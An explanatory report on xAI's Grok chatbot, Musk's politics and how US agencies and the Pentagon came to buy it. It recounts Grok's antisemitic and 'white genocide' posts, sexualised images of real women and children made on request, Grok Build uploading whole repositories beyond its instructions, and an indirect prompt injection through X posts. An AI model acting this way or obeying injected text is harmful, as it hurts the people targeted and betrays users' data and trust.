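# Elon Musk, Grok and trust in US government AI contracts

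## What are Grok and xAI, and how does the US government buy AI?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. The name also refers to the large language models that run the chatbot, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text. The US Department of Defense and civilian federal agencies began buying access to Grok in 2025 and expanded that access in 2026. Over the same two years, the public chatbot caused a series of scandals, including one in July 2025 when it praised Adolf Hitler, and Musk worked for President Donald Trump, fell out with him and came back. Musk's ownership and public behavior were an issue with Grok from the start, though people who buy office software seldom ask who owns the vendor or how the owner behaves in public.

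### Grok, X and SpaceX

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. After ChatGPT became a success, he complained that its makers were training it to be politically correct, and in April 2023 he promised a rival called "TruthGPT". It launched that November as Grok, at first only for paying subscribers to X, the social network Musk had bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Truth-seeking is still part of the pitch, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, defines it as the pursuit of "what is objectively true about reality". Truth-seeking is also one of two requirements that federal rules now set for the language models agencies buy.

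X gives Grok an audience and a constant supply of new text. Users can call on Grok under a post, and it replies there in public. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok at the end of March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. Because the replies are published under Grok's own name, a bad answer can reach many people, a risk that most chatbots avoid by answering in private.

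xAI bought X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), put xAI's worth at $250 billion. Control stayed where it was, because Musk controlled all three companies. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of shareholder votes after the June 2026 listing, mostly through a class of share that carries ten votes each. An outside shareholder who dislikes something Grok has done can sell, but cannot outvote him.

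Grok's developer has gone by several names. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026 and that Musk promised another change on 4 October. By mid-October the company was calling itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced the product as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for its secure government satellite network. The developer is the same in each case, and this report calls it xAI. "Grok for Government" means the versions xAI sells to US agencies, which are separate from the public chatbot on X.

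The October name followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. In the technology industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field. The order instead uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A federal document from October 2026 or later may therefore use "super intelligence" for an ordinary chatbot.

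Agencies have not switched terms consistently. Giella found a State Department page that calls a supply-chain agreement the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. Anyone searching for federal AI purchases from late 2026 has to try both terms.

### Musk as donor, official and contractor

Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative that cut staff, grants and contracts across the government, though his formal post was senior adviser to the president. He and Trump quarrelled publicly within days of his departure but later reconciled, and in May 2026 Musk accompanied Trump to China in a business delegation. Constantin notes that on the day of the Super Intelligence order, Musk was one of six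 technology leaders who signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits for the most advanced models.

Musk also heads SpaceX, one of the government's most important contractors, whose government business is much larger than Grok's. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), US agencies accounted for a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or roughly $3.7 billion. That revenue total includes xAI and X, so the government's share of the rocket and satellite business alone is probably higher. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch programme, and all five American cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station.

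SpaceX has treated Musk's position as a commercial risk in its prospectus. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) highlights two of the prospectus's warnings. SpaceX could lose government business if relations with the Trump administration sour, and foreign governments and private customers could avoid the company if it looks too close to the US government. The analysis adds that the prospectus mentions Musk's former job as Trump's adviser but does not list DOGE as a risk factor.

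### How a developer can shape a chatbot's political answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. Economists disagree, so the answer depends a good deal on which studies the chatbot mentions first and how firmly it states a conclusion. A developer can influence both through training, the system prompt and the sources the chatbot searches.

Developers train a model in stages. They first run a huge body of text through it and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The choice of text matters because a model trained on a great deal of one kind of commentary is more likely to repeat its phrases and assumptions. Later, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Whoever writes the scoring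 guide has to decide what a good answer on the minimum wage looks like, which is partly a political decision even when the writer doesn't want it to be. Training is slow and expensive, and its effects are hard to trace because nobody can inspect the weights and identify the sentence that caused a political slant.

A model can also pick up a political tilt through distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs. In April 2026, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Some of Grok's behavior may therefore come from OpenAI, the competitor whose politics Musk set out to correct, though his testimony does not show how much.

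The system prompt is far quicker to change. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. The model receives the instructions and the user's question as one text and produces an answer that fits both. A developer could add a line such as "treat mainstream economists with suspicion" in the morning and alter answers to the minimum-wage question by the afternoon. The same line would probably also alter answers about tariffs, inflation and central banks, even if nobody intended it. The method's weakness is that each instruction applies to every question, but its author may test it on only a handful. xAI publishes system prompts for the public Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders can read the instructions, but they cannot tell from them how the model will respond.

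A chatbot with a search tool turns the user's question into queries, collects passages from the results and adds them to the text from which it writes its answer. Even a model with balanced training will give a lopsided answer if the passages are lopsided. Grok's connection to X matters most at this stage. SpaceX argues that direct access to X makes Grok more truthful, by "grounding outputs in up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints". The claim about up-to-date knowledge is fair, since posts on X often run ahead of the news. The claim about diverse viewpoints is more doubtful, because people who post on X are not a cross-section of the public, and the company that develops Grok also runs the network and decides how it ranks posts. In July 2025, users found Grok looking up Musk's views before it answered a question about the Middle East.

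These influences can vary separately, which makes Grok harder for a government buyer to evaluate. xAI could sell an agency the same trained model with a different system prompt and no access to X, and the answers might change considerably. A test of the public chatbot is therefore only indirect evidence about Grok for Government, and a clean result on the government version would not show that the version on X is free of problems.

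### How an agency buys a model

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of rules on competition, pricing and standard contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) keeps a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule so that each agency doesn't have to negotiate alone. GSA agrees terms and maximum prices with a vendor and lists its products, though a listing doesn't guarantee any sales. Agencies can then place orders under those terms, usually after comparing a few listed offers.

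OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating a single software deal on behalf of the whole government, often through the Multiple Award Schedule. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced a OneGov deal that let agencies order ChatGPT through the schedule for $1 per agency. In September, GSA (2025) announced a deal for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast at 42 cents per organisation for 18 months, ending in March 2027. In November, GSA (2025) announced a 25-cent deal with Perplexity, an AI search company, and called it the first "direct" OneGov deal, with Perplexity holding its own contract on the schedule. Earlier vendors had presumably reached agencies through resellers.

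Prices this low bring developers almost no revenue. Developers most likely offer them so that federal employees get used to their products before the discount ends. Grok's discount ends in the spring of 2027, when it will become clearer what agencies are willing to pay for it. Until then, a OneGov order is weak evidence of how much an agency wants the product.

The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress created for research and prototypes. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to these agreements. The two sides negotiate their own terms, including those on intellectual property and accounting, which suits technology firms that lack the bookkeeping a normal defence contract requires. If a firm won the prototype work in a competition and completes it successfully, the Pentagon can give it the full production work without another competition.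 Officials like these agreements, and critics dislike them, because they are fast and leave out many of the usual checks.

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions. The Pentagon used prototype agreements for these awards. xAI's was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon could spend much less.

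### Permission to sell, security authorisation and use

A schedule listing or a OneGov deal only gives the vendor permission to sell, though news reports often treat such a deal as proof that the government is using a chatbot. Before employees can put sensitive information into the product, security officials have to authorise it, and then someone has to switch it on and find a use for it.

Civilian agencies review the security of cloud software through a programme called FedRAMP. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels. Level 2 covers information that is public or close to it. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must still protect, such as personnel files or technical drawings. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that material and unclassified national security systems, and it requires stricter separation from a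 vendor's other customers. Level 6 covers secret information.

Agencies could buy Grok before it had the higher clearances needed for sensitive work. Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025) reported that the 42-cent deal included an "upgrade path" to higher FedRAMP and Defense Department levels. By the end of August 2026, both Grok for Government and the military version of ChatGPT had Level 5 approval, according to Jamison's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026).

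Security reviewers check things like encryption, access and where data is stored, and they do not assess the chatbot's answers. Level 5 approval means that exchanges with a chatbot are well protected, but the chatbot can still give slanted or false answers.

Use is the hardest of these things to establish. Grok joined a Google model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI models, on 31 August 2026, more than thirteen months after the prototype award (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Three million people have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*), but they can choose Gemini or ChatGPT instead of Grok. As a rough comparison, by SpaceX's own count, only about a fifth of the people who used X or Grok in a month used Grok's AI features.

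## What did Grok and Elon Musk do that caused controversy?

In February 2025, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the episode reflected well on xAI because the prompt was open and outsiders could catch the problem. But one employee had been able to rewrite Grok's instructions, and users noticed before the company did.

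### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated topics by discussing race in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and received an explanation of "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of an extermination campaign. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed that claim. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily. Days before the replies appeared, the Trump administration had resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States.

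VentureBeat found Grok's replies coherent and sometimes nuanced, with statistics on farm murders, but they had nothing to do with the questions. A line in the system prompt would produce that pattern. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

xAI ignored reporters for more than a day. It then announced that at about 3:15 am Pacific time somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review and broken its policies. xAI did not name the person or publish the line. Grok itself told users that its prompt had instructed it to accept the genocide narrative as real, but the article *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* warns against relying on that, because language models often invent explanations.

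Soon afterwards Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI blamed the same modification. It isn't obvious how an instruction about South Africa would have that effect, and outsiders can't check whether it did without seeing its text.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watching Grok's answers around the clock. Eight weeks later Grok was praising Hitler.

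### The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. That was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

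By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. It identified a woman in a screenshot, apparently wrongly, as an X user who had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It then singled out the surname on the account, Steinberg, with the words "every damn time". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, Grok answered Hitler. Other users got it to write violent rape stories. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and GSA dropped a plan to give the chatbot to its staff.

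xAI published a detailed account on 12 July. The trouble began, it said, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when the company updated a "code path upstream" of the Grok account on X. This was presumably part of the software that collects a user's post, adds instructions and passes the result to the model. The model itself did not change. The update accidentally brought back a set of instructions that xAI had retired, and the software began adding them to what the model received.

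The old instructions described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for being blunt and unapologetic, often with a right-wing flavour. Grok was not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and it was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said this last instruction was responsible for much of the harmful output. Grok replies inside a thread, so its input includes other people's posts. If those posts contained hate speech, matching their tone meant producing more of it.

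Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. They looked for the cause by removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behavior stopped. They blamed three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction about matching tone, and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI switched the account off at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, tested it on simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It said no other service running on its models had been affected.

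The account is unusually specific for a company explaining an embarrassment, and the mechanism is plausible, but it leaves much unexplained. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. So the prompts xAI published under its May promise did not show the public everything that could end up in Grok's instructions. Musk said more briefly on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

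xAI also wavered over the "politically incorrect" line from the weekend. It removed the line on 8 July, did not list it among the causes, and then restored it with a requirement for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. Either xAI had satisfied itself that the line was harmless, or it wanted that tone enough to accept some risk.

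Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism by tweaking a system prompt, so Grok's training must have been at fault too. His claim about other models is probably too strong, since people do find ways around their safeguards, but a prompt can only bring out what training has left in the model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that developers train these models on unfiltered online text, and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it.

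Within a week, the incident also affected Grok 4, a newer model that xAI released on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found posts about the scandal and answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed this by instructing the model not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

The next big scandal came from a product feature, not a rogue employee or stray code. In December 2025, xAI rolled out image editing for Grok on X. Users began replying to photographs of women and children with requests to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok publicly complied.

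Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how Grok differed from earlier tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake images). Previously, someone needed a special tool and a photo of the target, and had to generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. With Grok, they could do all of this with a single reply under the victim's own photo. The practice took off after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

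Several people tried to estimate how many of the images were sexual. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the earliest of these counts in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted Grok's output for a day, and Bloomberg published her result in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues made an estimate for The New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, made another, which The Decoder detailed in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

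| Count | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A Google model described 20,000 images; Bouchaud checked 100 by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of images the Grok account posted | About 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; reporters checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
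| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000, scaled up to about 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of adults or children |

The two big totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and made a conservative estimate, while CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither method established whether the people pictured had consented, so a user who asked for a bikini picture of herself would count the same as a victim.

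Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Fortune (2026) reported that sexualised pictures made up 85% of the output she saw, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The newspaper's total works out at about 20,000 an hour. Either she sampled a quiet day or, more likely, her collection missed much of the output. Even so, her figure was far above that for the five other leading sites for such images, which averaged 79 new ones an hour.

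The figures for children are based on few cases. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the uncertainty. Bouchaud found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire among 20,000. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. The counts were mostly of images showing swimwear or underwear, so his statement doesn't contradict or address them.

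X restricted image creation by the Grok account to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. By 13 and 14 January the share of images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). However, Grok's website and app would still make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity.

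The problem shrank but did not disappear. Fontana and colleagues sampled two million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026, about 50,000 of which contained a generated image. They used a model to find cases where a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied, and people checked the results. About 1,500 conversations qualified, or 3% of those with images. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. This definition is much narrower than CCDH's, so comparing CCDH's 65% with this 3% would overstate xAI's improvement. Some images were also gone before the researchers could download them, perhaps because X had removed them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such material was still online.

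Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. Britain, the European Commission and California, among others, opened investigations, and victims sued.

### The Grok Build uploads of July 2026

Grok Build is xAI's coding agent, a program that a developer runs in a folder of code and instructs in ordinary language. Any such tool has to send some code to its maker, because the model runs on the maker's servers. The independent researcher cereblab intercepted the traffic and found that Grok Build was sending everything in the folder (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026).

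cereblab planted a file containing a unique marker in a repository, which is a project's files together with the record of past changes. The instruction to Grok Build was to reply "OK" and read nothing. The tool uploaded the whole repository anyway. cereblab rebuilt it from the intercepted data and found the marked file inside, then got the same result with a second repository. In another test, on 12 GB of files the model never read, 192 KB went to the model and at least 5.1 GiB went to a storage area run by xAI before cereblab stopped recording.

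Developers sometimes save a password by mistake and delete it later, but the password remains in the record of changes, which Grok Build uploaded to xAI. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, because the setting controls only whether xAI may train on the data. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

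cereblab was careful to list what the tests did not prove. They showed that xAI received and stored the files, but not that it trained on them. In cereblab's comparison, the rival tools Claude Code and Codex sent no copy of the repository, although they do send the files they open.

The uploads stopped on 13 July. xAI had changed a setting on its servers but not the program on users' machines, and The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that it could turn uploading back on in the same way. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything it had collected. xAI said it had never stored code from business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. It then published the tool's source code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload system that appeared to be disabled. None of this explained why xAI had copied whole repositories, and The Hacker News noted that the company had not said how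 many users were affected.

### Musk's own conduct

Musk also caused controversy through his own actions, apart from Grok's failures. After he bought Twitter, he restored the accounts of avowed white supremacists and cut much of the safety staff. In December 2024 he endorsed Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, ahead of a national election. In January 2026, when the British prime minister raised the possibility of banning X over the sexualised images, Musk called the British government "fascist".

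The best-known episode took place on 20 January 2025 at a rally for Trump's inauguration. Musk put his hand to his chest and threw his arm out straight, then turned and did it again. Many observers thought it resembled a Nazi salute, and Musk mocked the accusation. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, defended him, but many other Jewish organisations did not. In July the same group called the Grok update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", which shows that people can judge Grok separately from Musk.

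Musk's work at DOGE also drew complaints of a conflict of interest, because the government he was helping to cut also bought from his companies and regulated them. In April 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE staff were using Grok heavily. It also reported a claim that Environmental Protection Agency officials had warned managers that DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language in staff communications.

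Musk and Trump fell out that June. Musk called the president's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", and Trump suggested that ending Musk's government contracts would be an easy way to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule NASA relies on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but retracted the statement within hours. In July he announced a new political party, which achieved little, and by the autumn he and Trump were on speaking terms again. The Pentagon made its first award to xAI during this dispute, so Musk's personal favour with Trump is a poor explanation for it.

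### Which complaints matter for a government version

The complaints against Grok concern offensive output, unreliability, weak security and its owner's politics. Not all of them apply to Grok for Government.

Much of the offensive output depended on X. Grok wrote the July posts while reading hostile threads under instructions to match their tone, and Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that the account on X had weaker content rules than the Grok app. An agency could use Grok without X or image editing, but it would still depend on xAI's training and on how the company handles changes. Between February and July 2025, xAI failed to stop three sets of bad instructions from getting into Grok's prompt. An agency would want to know who can edit its version's prompt and whether it can see edits before they take effect.

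Grok has been unreliable in ways that would matter in any office. In August 2026 a bug made it answer some users in gibberish, mainly on its Grok Lite site, according to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). The next month, a failure at xAI's Memphis data centre took Grok down for more than three hours (Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Those failures are easy to see, and a government version hosted elsewhere might avoid an outage in Memphis. Plausible errors are worse, because an analyst who got one at work might have no reason to doubt it. In September 2025, for example, Grok named an innocent Canadian as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from a fake television-station account.

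Security probably matters most at the Pentagon. Grok Build's uploads affected ordinary subscribers, and a government contract would presumably forbid them, as the business agreements did. But xAI could change what the tool sent without updating the installed program, so a test on one day is weak evidence of what the program will send the next.

Searching X also makes Grok vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will later read. Willison described a February 2025 demonstration in which a user posted an invented word on X along with instructions. From then on, Grok answered anyone who used the word with a haiku praising a particular software product. A foreign intelligence service could try the same technique on a government version that searches X or the open web.

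Musk's politics would matter if they shaped Grok's answers, and there is evidence that the public version has sometimes looked up his opinions before answering. His politics could also discourage employees from using a tool that works well. Musk could also threaten to withdraw a service during a quarrel, as he did with the Dragon spacecraft, and no test of the model would reveal that risk. An agency could replace a chatbot far more easily than NASA could replace a spacecraft, but this would become harder once the agency's daily work depended on the chatbot.

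## How did Grok come to be used by the Pentagon and civilian agencies?

Federal staff seem to have used Grok before any agency had a standing deal to buy it. Reuters reported in April 2025 that DOGE staff were using the chatbot heavily, but xAI did not announce its place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule until 14 July (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). DOGE staff could have used the public chatbot through ordinary accounts, which would have needed no purchase. They also worked for Grok's owner, so their heavy use of it is poor evidence of what other officials thought.

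According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, xAI representatives met with representatives of GSA, a civilian buyer, on 4 June 2025, days after Musk left the government. Musk did not attend.

### The Pentagon awards of July 2025

The Pentagon reached an agreement with xAI before the civilian agencies did. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for spreading AI through the department, had already made an award to OpenAI. On 14 July 2025 it added Anthropic, Google and xAI, DefenseScoop reported. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon had reportedly committed to spending only $2 million on each.

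The four companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks largely by itself, such as collecting documents, comparing them and drafting a summary. The office wanted to use these workflows in combat-related work, intelligence and business systems, but Albon noted that it did not specify any missions.

xAI received its award six days after Grok's antisemitic posts. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) pointed out that the company had apologised only days before. Officials had almost certainly picked xAI before the posts appeared, since they would have needed time to negotiate the agreement. They could still have held back the announcement, and they chose not to.

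Glenn Parham, a former Pentagon official, told NBC News that month that xAI had not been part of the planning. In September, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked whether Musk had received "undue consideration", noting that he had had access to sensitive contracting data while he worked for the government. Warren's office (2025) quoted a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that the award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months.

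Parham's account is good evidence that xAI joined late, but it doesn't establish why. As a former official, he can describe only the planning that took place while he was there. Somebody may have done Musk a favor, or the office may have decided to sign up every leading American developer, which would fit with xAI getting the same contract ceiling as its three rivals. xAI was also a stronger candidate by July than earlier in the year, having just released Grok 4.

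### How GSA dropped Grok and took it back

GSA had planned to give xAI a deal like the ones it was arranging with OpenAI and Anthropic. Wired reported that the plan fell through after the July posts, according to FedScoop. A GSA spokesperson said in August that the agency was considering all AI companies "equally" and that nobody should read a model's absence as a final decision. By then, xAI had announced its schedule listing, so agencies may have been able to order Grok at the normal price even though GSA had not arranged a discount.

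GSA's AI safety team, which examines families of models before the agency approves them, then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from GSA's data scientists. The team's process includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. The team tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause. The Office of the Chief Data Officer reviewed the results and decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

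FedScoop's report of this decision includes no scores or pass mark, so it's unclear by how much Grok 4 passed. If testers used a clean copy of Grok 4, it would have lacked both the retired instructions and the hostile X threads that xAI blamed for the July posts. The test could identify a model that readily produced antisemitic text, but it could not show whether xAI would let bad instructions through again. A GSA official said the agency was continuing to monitor the models and run safety tests, which would help only if GSA tested the version that agencies received.

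GSA announced the deal on 25 September 2025, eleven weeks after the posts. Grok was still not available on USAi, GSA's site for evaluating models, which already offered products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Musk's relations with Trump had improved that week. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, noted that the two men had shaken hands at a memorial service on the Sunday before the announcement, their first public conversation since the quarrel. In GSA's press release, Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration". GSA can hardly have done its testing in the four days after the handshake, so the reconciliation probably didn't start the process, though it may have made the deal easier to finish.

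### What the 42 cents buys

News organisations agreed on the price, 42 cents, but disagreed about what would end in March 2027. Nextgov reported that Grok would be available for federal work until then. MeriTalk reported that agencies had until then to sign up, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reported that they could buy at that price through that month. FedScoop gave the same deadline but added that the offer would last 18 months for an agency that bought it. If those 18 months start with the purchase, an agency that joined in March 2027 would keep the low price until September 2028.

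GSA's wording suggests a single discount period for all agencies. GSA described the offer as "in place for 18 months" and "valid until March 2027", and made the agreement effective on the day of the announcement, 25 September 2025. Eighteen months from then is 25 March 2027, so the two phrases agree. On this reading, an agency that orders in January 2027 gets about two months at the discount. GSA did not say what happens to an order placed just before the end, and the terms of that order could provide for something else.

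The price is per organisation, not per user, and covers both Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a version designed to cost less to run. xAI promised introductory training and a team of engineers to help agencies set up the models. The discount does not cover the more secure subscriptions, which meet FedRAMP or Pentagon standards and come with extra features and higher usage limits. GSA gave no price for these. An agency could therefore try Grok for less than a dollar, but would have to negotiate a separate price before using it for sensitive work.

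According to Roytburg, OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1, Google was charging 47 cents and Meta was giving its models away. These differences were too small to sway any agency. Musk apparently chose 42 cents as a joke about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic novel in which 42 is the answer to life, the universe and everything. The deal's length probably mattered more to xAI than its price did to agencies. At 18 months, it was the longest OneGov agreement for AI yet, which gave federal employees more time to get used to Grok.

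### Hegseth's promise and the classified networks

On 22 December 2025, the Pentagon made a further agreement with xAI to put Grok on GenAI.mil, a portal that had opened that month with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave early 2026 as the target for adding Grok. In *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), xAI promised access for 3 million military and civilian employees at Impact Level 5.

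On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's site in South Texas. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month" and thanked Musk by name. Four days before the speech, X had restricted Grok's image tool because of the sexualised pictures, and Britain's online safety regulator announced an investigation on the day Hegseth spoke. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reported that the Pentagon did not immediately respond to questions about Grok's problems.

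Hegseth said he wanted suppliers' systems to be free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He dismissed models that "won't allow you to fight wars" and promised that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke". An official with those priorities would worry most about a model that refuses requests. Grok's worst scandals had mostly come from complying too readily, as when it matched the tone of hateful threads and undressed strangers in photos on request. Hegseth may have seen these as problems for a social network rather than for an army.

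Hegseth also planned to use AI for more than an office chatbot. He said that leading AI models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. He gave the armed services and other parts of the department 30 days to submit catalogues of their data, and said the data made available to AI would include intelligence.

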